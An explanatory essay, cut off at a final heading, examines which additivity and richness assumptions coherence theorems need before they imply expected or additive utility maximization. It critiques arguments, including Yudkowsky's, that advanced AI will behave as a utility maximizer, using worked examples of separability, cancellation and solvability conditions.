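# What additivity assumptions coherence theorems need before they imply utility maximization

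## What do coherence arguments claim, and where could values be added up?

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices fit together. On its standard account, a rational agent facing uncertainty maximizes expected utility. It gives each possible outcome a number, averages the numbers for each option using the outcomes' probabilities, and picks the option with the highest average. Coherence arguments claim that agents who avoid self-defeating choices will act as expected utility maximizers. Economists and philosophers developed these arguments as a standard for human rationality. Since the late 2000s, writers on AI safety have used them to predict that very capable AI systems, being good at avoiding waste, will behave as if they maximized expected utility. Many of these writers add that such systems will therefore pursue goals.

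Coherence arguments use sums in many places. Expected utility is a sum, and so is the total loss from a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each acceptable to the agent but together lose money whatever happens. Avoiding waste does not obviously require adding anything, so each sum needs its own justification.

### Preferences, utility and lotteries

Coherence arguments start from a preference relation, an agent's ranking of options by "at least as good as" (written ≽). If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B). If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them (A ~ B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam.

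A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. For the traveller, the numbers could be 1 for Amsterdam, 2 for Bangkok and 3 for Cardiff. They could also be 1, 2 and 100, because only the order matters so far. With finitely many options, such numbers exist exactly when the ranking is complete (for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C).

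Averaging numbers of this kind gives meaningless results. Suppose one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, another has utilities 0 and 5, and a coin flip determines which option in a pair the agent gets. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order, but the second pair then averages 5 and looks better.

To get utilities that could be averaged, Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries, which are options that yield one of several prizes with known probabilities. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, the lottery's expected utility is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4, so Bangkok's utility is also 3/4. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff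 is 5 instead, Bangkok is 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The choice of zero and unit is still arbitrary, but it doesn't affect the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) if and only if there is a utility function whose expectation ranks the lotteries as the agent does. A theorem that connects axioms about preferences with a formula in this way is called a representation theorem.

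### A money pump

Suppose an agent's preferences run in a circle: A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A. It starts with A.

1. It pays a small fee to swap A for C, which it prefers.
2. It pays the fee again to swap C for B.
3. It pays once more to swap B for A.

The agent now has A again, as it did at the start, and has paid three fees. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book that defends this kind of reasoning, opens with an example set in 1955, in which a dean has three contracts for a candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers each rank to the one just below it, for the prestige, but prefers the lowest rank to the highest because it pays so much more. The dean charges $20 per swap and has made $60 by the time the candidate holds the original offer again.

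No utility function fits such an agent, since A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The agent has also followed a dominated strategy, because another available strategy (refusing every trade) was better in at least one respect it cares about and worse in none. Gustafsson requires that the agent know every offer in advance, because losing to someone better informed need not show irrationality. An agent that looks ahead would escape this pump after one trade, but Gustafsson builds others that foresight does not stop.

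All of this is an argument against cyclic preferences. It doesn't involve probabilities, and getting from it to expected utility requires further assumptions.

### From the pump to advanced AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a well-known attempt to argue from avoiding waste to maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, begins with a money pump in which an agent with circular preferences over pizza toppings makes three swaps, pays a penny for one of them, and ends up with the topping it started with. He presents this as one of many results showing that an agent who avoids a certain kind of waste must be consistent in a corresponding way. He concludes that, by default, a sufficiently advanced AI that is not visibly defeating itself will look to us at least approximately like an expected utility maximizer.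 He acknowledges that his demonstrations are only grounds for expecting that a theorem exists, not proofs, and refers readers to formal results such as Abraham Wald's complete class theorem.

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. An agent that does not act as an expected utility maximizer will, in some situations, follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
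3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as expected utility maximizers.

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales examines an argument with the same structure, but about exploitation instead of dominated strategies.

The conclusion concerns behaviour, and nobody need find a table of utilities inside the machine. Yudkowsky's illustration is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible from a fixed budget. If no single price per life fits the administrator's spending decisions, then moving some of the money around would save more people. So an administrator who does the job perfectly will act as though a life had a price, say $500,000, perhaps without ever having thought of a figure. (Options too big for the budget complicate this a little.)

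Premise 2 is a forecast about engineering. Developers work hard to make systems competent, and throwing away things one wants is a form of incompetence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts only the weaker claim that there is some pressure towards coherence, possibly too little to matter. The pressure would change a system only if the system noticed an inconsistency in its preferences, stood to lose enough from it, wanted to remove it, and could alter those preferences.

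Premise 1 goes beyond what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. Their theorem connects axioms with a formula and involves no trades or losses. Defending premise 1 therefore requires a separate argument for the axioms, such as a money pump. Gustafsson attempts this and finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence (the axiom that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery leaves their order unchanged), but only something close to a pump for the remaining axiom, continuity. The pump for completeness is disputed because an agent can escape it by taking account of what it has already turned down.

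### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

A successful coherence argument might show that an advanced AI has some utility function, that it maximizes the expectation of one, or that its utility is a sum over goods or over moments in time. These are separate claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Having some utility function is a very weak property. AI Impacts, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, points out that any history of behaviour, even that of an agent that only twitches on the ground, is consistent with a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

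Maximizing expected utility requires more than a complete and transitive ranking. Suppose a cautious agent ranks lotteries by their worst prize. Its ranking is complete and transitive, and the worst prize in pounds can serve as its utility function. But it is indifferent between getting nothing and a 99% chance of £100, because the worst outcome of both is getting nothing. An expected utility maximizer who prefers £100 to nothing would prefer the 99% chance. It is still debated whether departing from expected utility must leave an agent worse off. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

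An agent can maximize expected utility even if its utility is not a sum over goods. For example, an agent that wants shoes and measures utility in complete pairs can value a coin flip between four pairs and none at exactly two pairs, as expected utility maximization requires. Yet a left or right shoe alone adds nothing, while the two together add one. Assigning different numbers to the shoes would not make utility additive. If the agent is indifferent to getting a left shoe by itself, the term for left shoes must be the same with or without the shoe, and likewise for the right. The sum for a full pair would then equal the sum for no shoes, even though the agent prefers the pair.

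Yudkowsky's essay moves between these claims rather quickly. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples for nothing. Yudkowsky infers that a trader who avoids such losses must act as if each kind of fruit had a consistent relative value, such as 1 for an apple, 2 for an orange and 0.5 for a plum. With those values, a coin flip between one orange and three plums is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the value of the one apple given up for it.

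That line contains two additions. One averages over heads and tails. The other gives the 1.5, by valuing three plums at 0.5 each, which assumes that the third plum is worth as much as the first. What happened to Alice is not evidence for that assumption. A trader who wants each plum less after the first can avoid every losing cycle of trades, provided she ranks whole baskets consistently and never trades for one she ranks lower. Fixed rates may still describe her small trades around one basket, much as a price per life describes the administrator's spending from one budget, but the rates could be different around another basket.

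### Five places to look for a sum

An option usually has several coordinates, such as the possible states of the world (rain or no rain), the goods it contains, or the days it lasts. Coherence arguments may assume in five settings that values add up across coordinates, or at least that they don't interact.

- States of the world. The agent adds up what an option would bring in each state, weighting each by its probability. A walker who leaves the umbrella at home counts a soaking as equally bad however pleasant the walk would have been in the dry.
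- Bets. The agent values a set of bets at the sum of what it would pay for each alone, an assumption that appears in *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) as the package principle. Someone who would pay £4 for one raffle ticket and £3 for another pays £7 for both.
- Money and goods. The agent's utility is the value of its goods plus its money, so that what it would pay for a thing does not depend on how rich it is. A commuter would give £3 for a coffee on payday, and also on the day before.
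- Decision points. What it is rational to choose at a point depends only on the options still open from there, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. A diner choosing between fish and pasta takes no account of the steak she turned down ten minutes ago.
- Moments in time. The utility of a whole history is the sum of the utilities of its moments. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an everyday exception: someone who likes a glass of wine now and then, but not daily, cares less for tonight's glass after having had one yesterday.

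The principle about decision points requires only that branches the agent can no longer reach have no influence on the current choice. This is weaker than assuming that values add up.

### Separable is not yet additive

Schwarz illustrates the difference with a renter choosing between two flats. One is central, small and £800 a month, and the other is suburban, large and £600. The renter scores the central flat +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, a total of −2. The suburban flat gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so it ranks higher. The renter then adds two more considerations, the short commute and later mornings, and gives the central flat +1 for each and the suburban flat −1 for each. The totals become 0 and −2, so the central flat now ranks higher, although neither flat has changed. The ranking reversed because the location scores already included the commute and later mornings,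 so the renter counted them twice.

So the items in a sum have to be independent of one another in some sense, and the sense needs care. A coordinate is separable when the agent's ranking of what happens there does not depend on what happens at the others. Rent is plausibly like this: between flats of the same size in the same place, the renter wants the one for £400 rather than the one for £500, whatever the size and the place. Suppose size and location pass the same test. The renter might still prefer a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² when both cost £500, and have the opposite preference when both cost £400. Each of these comparisons changes two coordinates together, so they are no evidence against the separability of any single one. But no sum can fit them. With equal rents the rent term cancels, and what remains is

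size(50) + location(central) > size(40) + location(beach)

at £500, and the reverse inequality, between the very same numbers, at £400.

A sum therefore requires independence for every group of coordinates, not just for each one. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that this is also enough if the ranking is complete and transitive and at least three coordinates matter to the agent. His proof also assumes a technical condition when there are too many options to list. With only two coordinates, an extra condition is necessary.

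A ranking can be additive even if the formula for it is not a sum. For example, a gardener who ranks rectangular plots by area, length times width, would get the same order from log(length) + log(width). The two formulas are interchangeable only when there are no lotteries. If the choice is between a certain 2 × 2 plot and a coin flip between a 1 × 1 plot and a 3 × 3 one, a gardener who maximizes expected area takes the flip, because its average area is 5, compared with 4 for the certain plot. A gardener who maximizes the expected sum of logarithms takes the certain plot, because its value is log 4, compared with log 3 for the flip. Both gardeners rank the plots the same way and maximize expected utility, but only the second has a utility function that is a sum.

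## When can a ranking be written as a sum?

The gardener's ranking of plots by area is additive because logarithms turn a product into a sum. It can be harder to tell from a formula whether a ranking is additive. Suppose two shoppers rank baskets that hold x loaves of bread and y pieces of cheese, where x and y can be zero or any positive number, including fractions. Ruth prefers baskets with a higher x + y + xy, and Tom prefers baskets with a higher x + y + xy². Both formulas contain a product, so neither is the sum of a bread term and a cheese term.

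Ruth's ranking is still additive. Adding 1 to her formula gives 1 + x + y + xy = (1 + x)(1 + y), so log(1 + x) + log(1 + y) puts every pair of baskets in the same order as her formula does. Tom's ranking is not additive, because no sum of a function of bread and a function of cheese reproduces it.

Tom's ranking can't be written as a sum, because it breaks a condition that every ranking produced by a sum satisfies. Trying out formulas couldn't show this, since infinitely many formulas produce the same ranking.

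### Coordinate independence

When two options agree at some coordinate, coordinate independence means that changing the value they share there leaves their order as it was. With two coordinates,

(a, p) ≽ (b, p) if and only if (a, q) ≽ (b, q),

and the same goes for two baskets that share their amount of bread. Here a and b are amounts of bread, and p and q are amounts of cheese. Both shoppers pass, since each always wants more bread whatever the cheese, and more cheese whatever the bread.

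With three coordinates the condition is

(a, p, s) ≽ (b, q, s) if and only if (a, p, t) ≽ (b, q, t),

and likewise when the shared value is in one of the other two places. This is more demanding, because a may be better than b while p is worse than q. The agent's trade-off between two coordinates must come out the same whatever happens at the third. The renter who preferred the central flat at £500 and the beach flat at £400 failed exactly here. Applying the rule to one shared coordinate after another gives independence for every group of coordinates.

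If a sum represents a ranking, the ranking is coordinate independent, because the term for a shared value cancels, as the equal rents did for the two flats. In *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, Wakker (1988) lists "preferential independence", "strong separability" and "the sure-thing principle" among the condition's many names. The last is used when the coordinates are states of the world.

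People who violate this independence condition are easy to find. *An introduction to conjoint measurement*, a survey of methods for measuring preferences over options with several attributes, describes a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish. It also describes someone planning two days' meals who prefers pizza then steak to pizza on both days, but steak then pizza to steak on both days. Many decision analysts reply that such cases nearly always come from a bad list of attributes, and that a taste for variety should be its own attribute. Adding that attribute may let the ranking be written as a sum, but the sum will no longer be over the two meals alone.

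### What two coordinates need in addition

With only two goods, coordinate independence covers comparisons in which one of the goods stays fixed. It leaves open how different trade-offs between the goods fit together. A sum does not leave that open. Suppose a bread term v and a cheese term w represent an agent's ranking, and the agent ranks (a, q) ≽ (b, p) and (b, r) ≽ (c, q). Then

v(a) + w(q) ≥ v(b) + w(p)

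v(b) + w(r) ≥ v(c) + w(q).

Add the two lines. Both v(b) and w(q) now stand on each side, and cancelling them leaves v(a) + w(r) ≥ v(c) + w(p). So the agent must also rank (a, r) ≽ (c, p). An agent who always does so satisfies double cancellation. Two related conditions use only indifferences:

| Condition | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| Double cancellation | (a, q) ≽ (b, p) and (b, r) ≽ (c, q) | (a, r) ≽ (c, p) |
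| Thomsen condition | (a, q) ~ (b, p) and (b, r) ~ (c, q) | (a, r) ~ (c, p) |
| Hexagon condition | (a, q) ~ (b, p) and (a, r) ~ (b, q) ~ (c, p) | (b, r) ~ (c, q) |

The Thomsen condition requires that when two exact offsets join end to end, the combined changes also offset each other exactly. If changing bread from a to b exactly offsets changing cheese from q to p, and changing bread from b to c exactly offsets changing cheese from r to q, then changing bread from a to c must exactly offset changing cheese from r to p.

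Let a, b and c be increasing amounts of bread, and p, q and r increasing amounts of cheese, and write (a, p) for a of bread with p of cheese. Suppose (b, p) is as good as (a, q), and the three bundles two steps up from (a, p), which are (a, r), (b, q) and (c, p), are equally good. The hexagon condition requires that (b, r) is then as good as (c, q).

The names come from geometry. Debreu's *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1959) bases its proof on a result about three families of parallel lines in a plane, which Gerhard Thomsen had proved earlier under stronger assumptions. With bread on the horizontal axis and cheese on the vertical one, the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the agent's indifference curves are three families of curves. The ranking can be written as a sum when stretching and squeezing the two axes can turn all the indifference curves into parallel straight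 lines. In the hexagon condition, six baskets surround (b, q): (a, q), (a, r), (b, r), (c, q), (c, p) and (b, p). They are the corners of a hexagon whose sides run along verticals, horizontals and indifference curves, and it closes only if (b, r) and (c, q) lie on the same indifference curve.

For a complete and transitive ranking, double cancellation implies the Thomsen condition, which implies the hexagon condition. The hexagon condition covers only equal steps, but according to *Notes on Separability of Preferences* (2026), Edi Karni and Zvi Safra proved in 1998 that it is equivalent to the Thomsen condition if the ranking is also coordinate independent and exact matches exist wherever the proof requires them. A theorist can therefore assume whichever condition is most convenient. Double cancellation has an advantage in experiments because testing it doesn't require finding the exact point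 at which a subject is indifferent.

All these conditions are cases of one rule. If a list of comparisons has the option that is at least as good on the left, and each amount of each good appears as often on the left as on the right, then none of the preferences in the list can be strict. A ranking represented by a sum must obey this rule because the left-hand and right-hand totals add up to the same number. Narens (1974), in *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, proves that additive rankings obey it for lists of every length. If the set of options is finite, obeying it for every length is also sufficient for a ranking to be additive. When options vary smoothly enough, the theorem below requires checking only a few short lists.

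### The theorem

A coordinate is essential if changing it alone sometimes makes an option better or worse. Suppose that a ranking ≽ of options (x₁, …, xₙ) is complete and transitive. Suppose also that it is continuous, so that it doesn't jump when options change slightly, and that each coordinate can vary without gaps. Then:

1. If at least three coordinates are essential, ≽ is coordinate independent if and only if there are continuous functions v₁, …, vₙ such that (x₁, …, xₙ) ≽ (y₁, …, yₙ) exactly when v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) ≥ v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ).
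2. If exactly two coordinates are essential, such functions exist if and only if ≽ is coordinate independent and satisfies the Thomsen condition.
3. In both cases, other functions v₁*, …, vₙ* represent the same ranking as a sum if and only if vᵢ* = λvᵢ + cᵢ for every i, with a single positive number λ for all the coordinates and any constants cᵢ.

Debreu's 1960 paper is the usual reference for the version with continuity. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey took an algebraic approach, which they called "conjoint measurement". David Krantz, Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed it in *Foundations of Measurement* (1971). Instead of continuity, they assume restricted solvability (some amount between too little and too much of a good gives an exact match) and the Archimedean condition (enough small steps exceed any bounded gap). They also showed that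 these assumptions hold whenever Debreu's do. Wakker then proved that the functions in the sum must be continuous under Debreu's assumptions, which settled that the algebraic theorem is more general. Wakker's 1989 book, *Additive Representations of Preferences*, uses the hexagon condition for two coordinates. Root and Sadler (2026) restate that version in *A Theory of Network Games Part I* and call the hexagon condition the weakest they know of for the purpose.

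The third clause, on uniqueness, requires any rescaling to multiply every coordinate's term by the same factor. The gardener's log(length) + log(width) can become (3 log(length) + 5) + (3 log(width) − 2) without changing the ranking. It can't become 2 log(length) + log(width), which ranks a 4 × 1 plot above a 1 × 8 plot even though the second has twice the area.

The clause also applies only to sums. An agent facing risk may maximize the expectation of some other formula for the same ranking, such as area, as the gardeners' choice between a guaranteed plot and a coin flip showed. Root and Sadler give the same warning about the utilities they derive for players in games. The clause fails if only one coordinate is essential, because any increasing function of that coordinate then represents the ranking.

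Writing a ranking as a sum of this kind also assumes much less than giving each unit a fixed value. *An introduction to conjoint measurement* describes someone who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jackets to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No fixed value per garment fits both preferences, because the first would make three pairs of trousers worth more than three jackets and the second would make them worth less. A sum fits if, for instance, three pairs of trousers are worth 5, six pairs are worth 6, and three jackets are worth 4. Three pairs of trousers then beat three jackets by 5 to 4, and three of each beat six pairs of trousers by 9 to 6.

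Yudkowsky's fruit trader values a plum at 0.5 however many plums she already has, which would require the stronger property, a sum whose plum term is proportional to the number of plums. Root and Sadler distinguish this property from separability in a setting where the coordinates are the actions of a player's opponents. Separability gives them a sum with a term for each opponent. To make the terms proportional to the actions, they also need to assume a constant rate of substitution between opponents.

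### Building the sum from equal steps

A fixed difference on one coordinate can serve as a unit for measuring value on another, much as a rod laid end to end measures a plank. *An introduction to conjoint measurement* illustrates this with a consultant looking for an office. Starting from an office with a 20-minute commute and 70% of clients nearby, the consultant would accept five more minutes of commuting if the share of clients rose to 78%. Starting from 78%, the share would have to rise to 88% to offset the same five minutes. The steps from 70% to 78% and from 78% to 88% are therefore equal in value, although the first is eight percentage points and the second is ten.

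Applied to Ruth, who ranks baskets by x + y + xy, the method goes as follows.

1. Start from the empty basket and set v(0) = 0 for bread and w(0) = 0 for cheese. Take the gap between no bread and one loaf as the unit, so that v(1) = 1.
2. Find the amount of cheese that is exactly as good as that loaf. Ruth has (0, 1) ~ (1, 0), so w(1) = 1.
3. Continue up the cheese ladder. At each rung, add the loaf, and find how much cheese would be as good without it. Since (0, 3) ~ (1, 1), w(3) = 2. Since (0, 7) ~ (1, 3), w(7) = 3.
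4. Mark off bread in the same way, using the first piece of cheese as the rod. Since (3, 0) ~ (1, 1), v(3) = 2. Since (7, 0) ~ (3, 1), v(7) = 3.
5. Divide the unit. Look for an amount of bread and an amount of cheese that are equally good alone, and that together are exactly as good as one loaf. For Ruth both amounts are √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and each gets the value ½. Quarters and eighths follow in the same way, and the values of all other amounts lie between ever closer marks.

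The marks 0, 1, 3 and 7 have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, which equal log₂(1 + x) for each mark x. The method recovers Ruth's sum from her preferences alone.

It has also assumed that marked baskets with the same total value are equally good, which the steps alone don't guarantee. Four of the marked baskets have a total value of 3: (0, 7), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (7, 0). Step 3 makes the first two equally good and step 4 makes the last two equally good, but neither step compares (1, 3) with (3, 1). The hexagon condition, applied to the rungs at 0, 1 and 3 on both ladders, makes these two equally good. Ruth's ranking satisfies the condition here because her formula gives 7 for both baskets. Further applications of the condition cover the larger totals and the finer steps.

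The construction also explains the uniqueness clause. The agent's indifferences determine everything except what the measurer chooses: where to put the zeros, which accounts for the constants cᵢ, and which gap to call 1, which accounts for λ.

### Where the construction fails for Tom

Tom ranks baskets by x + y + xy². For Tom too, (0, 1) ~ (1, 0), and (0, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 0) are equally good, with 3 points each, so the first three rungs on both ladders are again 0, 1 and 3. The ladders give (1, 3) and (3, 1) the same total value, 3. But Tom strictly prefers (1, 3), which scores 1 + 3 + 9 = 13, to (3, 1), which scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7.

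Tom and Ruth differ in how the stretches of bread compare with each other. If Tom has no cheese, one piece exactly makes up for dropping from one loaf to none, and one piece also makes up for dropping from three loaves to one, so the two stretches look equal. If he already has one piece, he needs two more to make up for the first drop but only one more for the second. For Ruth, the two stretches are equal however much cheese she has. Bread is worth more to both of them when they have cheese to go with it, so that alone can't explain the difference.

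One can catch the problem without building any ladders, by checking the Thomsen condition on three pairs of baskets:

- (1, 1) ~ (0, 3), since both score 3.
- (0, 5) ~ (2, 1), since both score 5.
- (1, 5) ≻ (2, 3), since the scores are 31 and 23.

If Tom's ranking could be written as the sum of a bread term v and a cheese term w, the two indifferences would give v(1) + w(1) = v(0) + w(3) and v(0) + w(5) = v(2) + w(1). Adding the equations and cancelling v(0) and w(1) leaves v(1) + w(5) = v(2) + w(3). Tom would then have to be indifferent between (1, 5) and (2, 3), and he isn't. The argument applies to any functions v and w, so no such sum can represent his ranking. Changing Tom's formula in a way that keeps the ranking, such as taking its logarithm or its square, doesn't help either, because the three comparisons stay the same.

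*Notes on Separability of Preferences* takes a similar, older example from Peter Fishburn's 1970 textbook *Utility Theory for Decision Making*. With the formula xy + xʸ, the baskets (2, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4, and (1, 5) and (3, 1) both score 6. The Thomsen condition then requires indifference between (2, 5) and (3, 3), but they score 42 and 36. This formula also rises in both goods over the amounts in the example, so coordinate independence again holds even though the Thomsen condition fails.

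### Why a third coordinate makes the Thomsen condition redundant

Let Tom's baskets also contain z apples, each worth one point to him whatever else he has. His formula becomes x + y + xy² + z. He still wants more of each good regardless of the others, but he now violates coordinate independence, because his trade-off between bread and apples depends on the cheese. An extra loaf adds 1 + y² points, so it is worth one apple when he has no cheese and ten apples when he has three pieces. If he can have either one loaf or five apples, without cheese he takes the apples, by 5 points to 1. If three pieces of cheese come with either choice, he takes the loaf, by 13 points to 8.

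The fault was already there before the apples were added. Adding them gave Tom a second good to trade bread against, which revealed that the value of bread relative to other goods depends on how much cheese he has. Two ordinary preferences are now enough to show this, whereas testing the Thomsen condition required exact indifferences.

The same is true of any third good that matters to the agent. Suppose an agent satisfies coordinate independence over three goods, and its preferences between bread and cheese meet the two premises of the Thomsen condition, (a, q) ~ (b, p) and (b, r) ~ (c, q), when the third good is the same on both sides. Pick an amount s of the third good, and find an amount t that exactly offsets the difference between a and b:

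(a, q, s) ~ (b, q, t).

By the first premise (a, q, s) ~ (b, p, s), so (b, q, t) ~ (b, p, s) as well. Then three indifferences follow:

- (a, r, s) ~ (b, r, t), from (a, q, s) ~ (b, q, t), by changing the shared q to r.
- (b, r, t) ~ (c, q, t), which is the second premise with t as the shared amount of the third good.
- (c, q, t) ~ (c, p, s), from (b, q, t) ~ (b, p, s), by changing the shared b to c.

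Together they give (a, r, s) ~ (c, p, s), which is the conclusion of the Thomsen condition. So coordinate independence over three goods implies the Thomsen condition, which doesn't need to be assumed separately.

The proof works only if the amount t exists. If the third good can't offset the whole difference between a and b at once, a proof has to use smaller steps, which also need exact matches. Having three coordinates is therefore not enough by itself. Gonzales, in *Additive Utility Without Restricted Solvability on Every Components*, drops the Thomsen condition only when restricted solvability holds for all three coordinates.

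With Tom's numbers, the chain breaks at two steps. If a = 1, b = 0, c = 2, p = 3, q = 1, r = 5 and s = 0, then (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) both score 3, so t = 2. The four baskets in the chain are (1, 5, 0), (0, 5, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 0), and they score 31, 7, 7 and 23. The drop from 31 to 7 comes from assuming that a loaf worth two apples beside one piece of cheese is still worth two beside five pieces, when it is actually worth 26 apples. The jump from 7 to 23 comes from assuming that the trade-off between cheese and apples is the same with two loaves as with none.

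### A trader cannot exploit the failure

Tom ranks bundles of x loaves of bread and y pieces of cheese by the utility function x + y + xy², so his ranking is complete and transitive. When he has three pieces of cheese and no bread, a trader notices that he is willing to give up two pieces for a loaf, since (0, 3) ~ (1, 1). The trader later finds him with one loaf and five pieces of cheese and proposes the same swap. Tom refuses, because it would take him from (1, 5) to (2, 3) and lower his utility from 31 to 23.

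He would make the opposite trade, from (2, 3) to (1, 5), and would even give up a sliver of cheese for it. Because he ranks whole baskets consistently, he never accepts a trade that lowers his score, so no series of trades can then return him to (2, 3). His exchange rates between bread and cheese vary from basket to basket in a way that no sum can reproduce, but no cycle of trades leaves him worse off.

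## How rich must the set of options be?

Ruth and Tom could have bread and cheese in any amount. The theorem on sums depends on this, because its proof repeatedly requires an amount of one good that exactly matches some amount of another. If shops sell only whole loaves and whole pieces of cheese, there may be no such amount.

The theorem therefore relies on two kinds of condition. Necessary conditions hold for every ranking that a sum represents: completeness, transitivity, coordinate independence, all the cancellation conditions and the Archimedean condition. Structural conditions are used in the proof, but some rankings that a sum represents violate them. These include solvability, continuity and connectedness (roughly, that the values on a coordinate have no gaps between them).

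Coherence arguments can at best support the necessary conditions for additive utility. A money pump, if it works, reveals a fault in an agent's preferences, but it can't show that the agent should have had more options, such as half a car. An argument that an agent who avoids waste must maximize a sum of utilities therefore has to assume that the agent's set of options is rich enough, which is sometimes false.

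### Exact matches

Restricted solvability requires that if changing one coordinate can both overshoot and undershoot a target, some value of that coordinate matches the target exactly. In symbols, if (a, p) ≽ z ≽ (b, p), then some c gives (c, p) ~ z, and likewise for the other coordinates. Ruth, who ranks baskets by x + y + xy, satisfies this condition. Suppose the target is three pieces of cheese without bread, which scores 3, and she has one piece of cheese. She is below the target with no bread, above it with five loaves, and exactly at it with one loaf.

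Unrestricted solvability requires that, with one component of an option held fixed, some amount of the other makes the option exactly as good as any given target. Ruth's preferences fail this condition, because with one piece of cheese in the basket, no amount of bread makes it as bad as an empty basket. An agent's preferences satisfy it if the agent ranks pairs of bank balances by their total and each balance can be any amount, including unlimited debt.

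Both versions of solvability easily fail when goods are indivisible. Suppose a shopper buys only whole loaves and whole pieces of cheese, and ranks baskets of x loaves and y pieces by 2x + 3y. One loaf scores 2, no cheese scores 0 and one piece scores 3, so no number of pieces matches the loaf. The ranking is a sum by construction, so restricted solvability isn't necessary for a ranking to be additive. Solvability can fail even when the gaps between options are too small to see. Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, give the example of x + y where x can be any real number but y must be a rational number. No value of y alone matches x = √2.

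Economists more often assume continuity than solvability. For ordinary divisible goods, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent away from the edges of the set of bundles, provided that the ranking and the set meet certain conditions. The ranking must be complete, transitive and weakly monotonic (more is never worse), and a third bundle must rank between any two of unequal value. The set must be convex, so that any mixture of two available bundles is also available, and bounded in the ordering by amounts. (Their list of equivalent conditions includes one called "Archimedean", but it concerns mixtures of bundles and differs from the condition below.) Without monotonicity, restricted solvability can hold where continuity fails. The theorem doesn't cover the shopper above, because bundles limited to whole loaves don't form a convex set.

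### Equal steps that never reach the target

In the ladders that measured Ruth's bread and cheese, every step is worth the same fixed difference on another coordinate. The Archimedean condition requires any such ladder to have finitely many rungs if it stays below some option. Ruth's cheese ladder (0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on) never ends, but it eventually passes every basket, so she satisfies the condition.

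An agent that puts one value strictly first can violate the Archimedean condition. Suppose an official ranks plans for a bridge by whether the bridge is safe, and compares the total money left in two accounts only when two plans are equally safe. Every extra pound in the first account is then worth one pound in the second, so the amounts £1, £2, £3 and so on form an infinite sequence of equal steps. Yet an unsafe bridge with any of these amounts ranks below a safe one with both accounts empty. A sum of values could represent this ranking only if safety were worth more than n pounds for every whole number n, and no real number is that large.

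Strict priority can also satisfy this form of the condition. If safety varies smoothly too and there is only one account, the official is never indifferent between two different plans, so there are no equal steps to test. Gonzales therefore uses a stronger version, also necessary for a sum, in which each step need only be worth at least some fixed difference. Strict priority violates this version because the safety levels 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on never reach 1, even though every rise outweighs a pound.

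### A ranking that passes the short tests

Suppose Anna can have up to three loaves and up to three pieces of cheese, all whole, and ranks the sixteen baskets by these scores, which come from an example by Gonzales:

| | No cheese | 1 piece | 2 pieces | 3 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bread | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 loaf | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 loaves | 15 | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| 3 loaves | 24 | 30 | 33 | 36 |

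The scores rise along every row and down every column, so Anna satisfies coordinate independence. She satisfies the Thomsen condition because no two of her indifferences join end to end in the way it describes. She even passes double cancellation. But she has three indifferences, with loaves written first:

(0, 3) ~ (1, 1), (1, 0) ~ (0, 2), (2, 2) ~ (3, 0).

If a bread term v and a cheese term w represented her ranking, adding the three equations and cancelling would leave v(2) + w(3) = v(3) + w(1). She would then be indifferent between (2, 3) and (3, 1), but these score 27 and 30.

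Detecting Anna's violation takes a list of four comparisons. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002) note that the short tests are enough only when the options resemble a continuum and the ranking behaves consistently on it. In a 1983 passage that Ghosh and colleagues quote, Duncan Luce and Louis Narens wrote that they had once thought weakening solvability was mostly a technical matter and now knew this to be false.

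### How many coordinates need exact matches?

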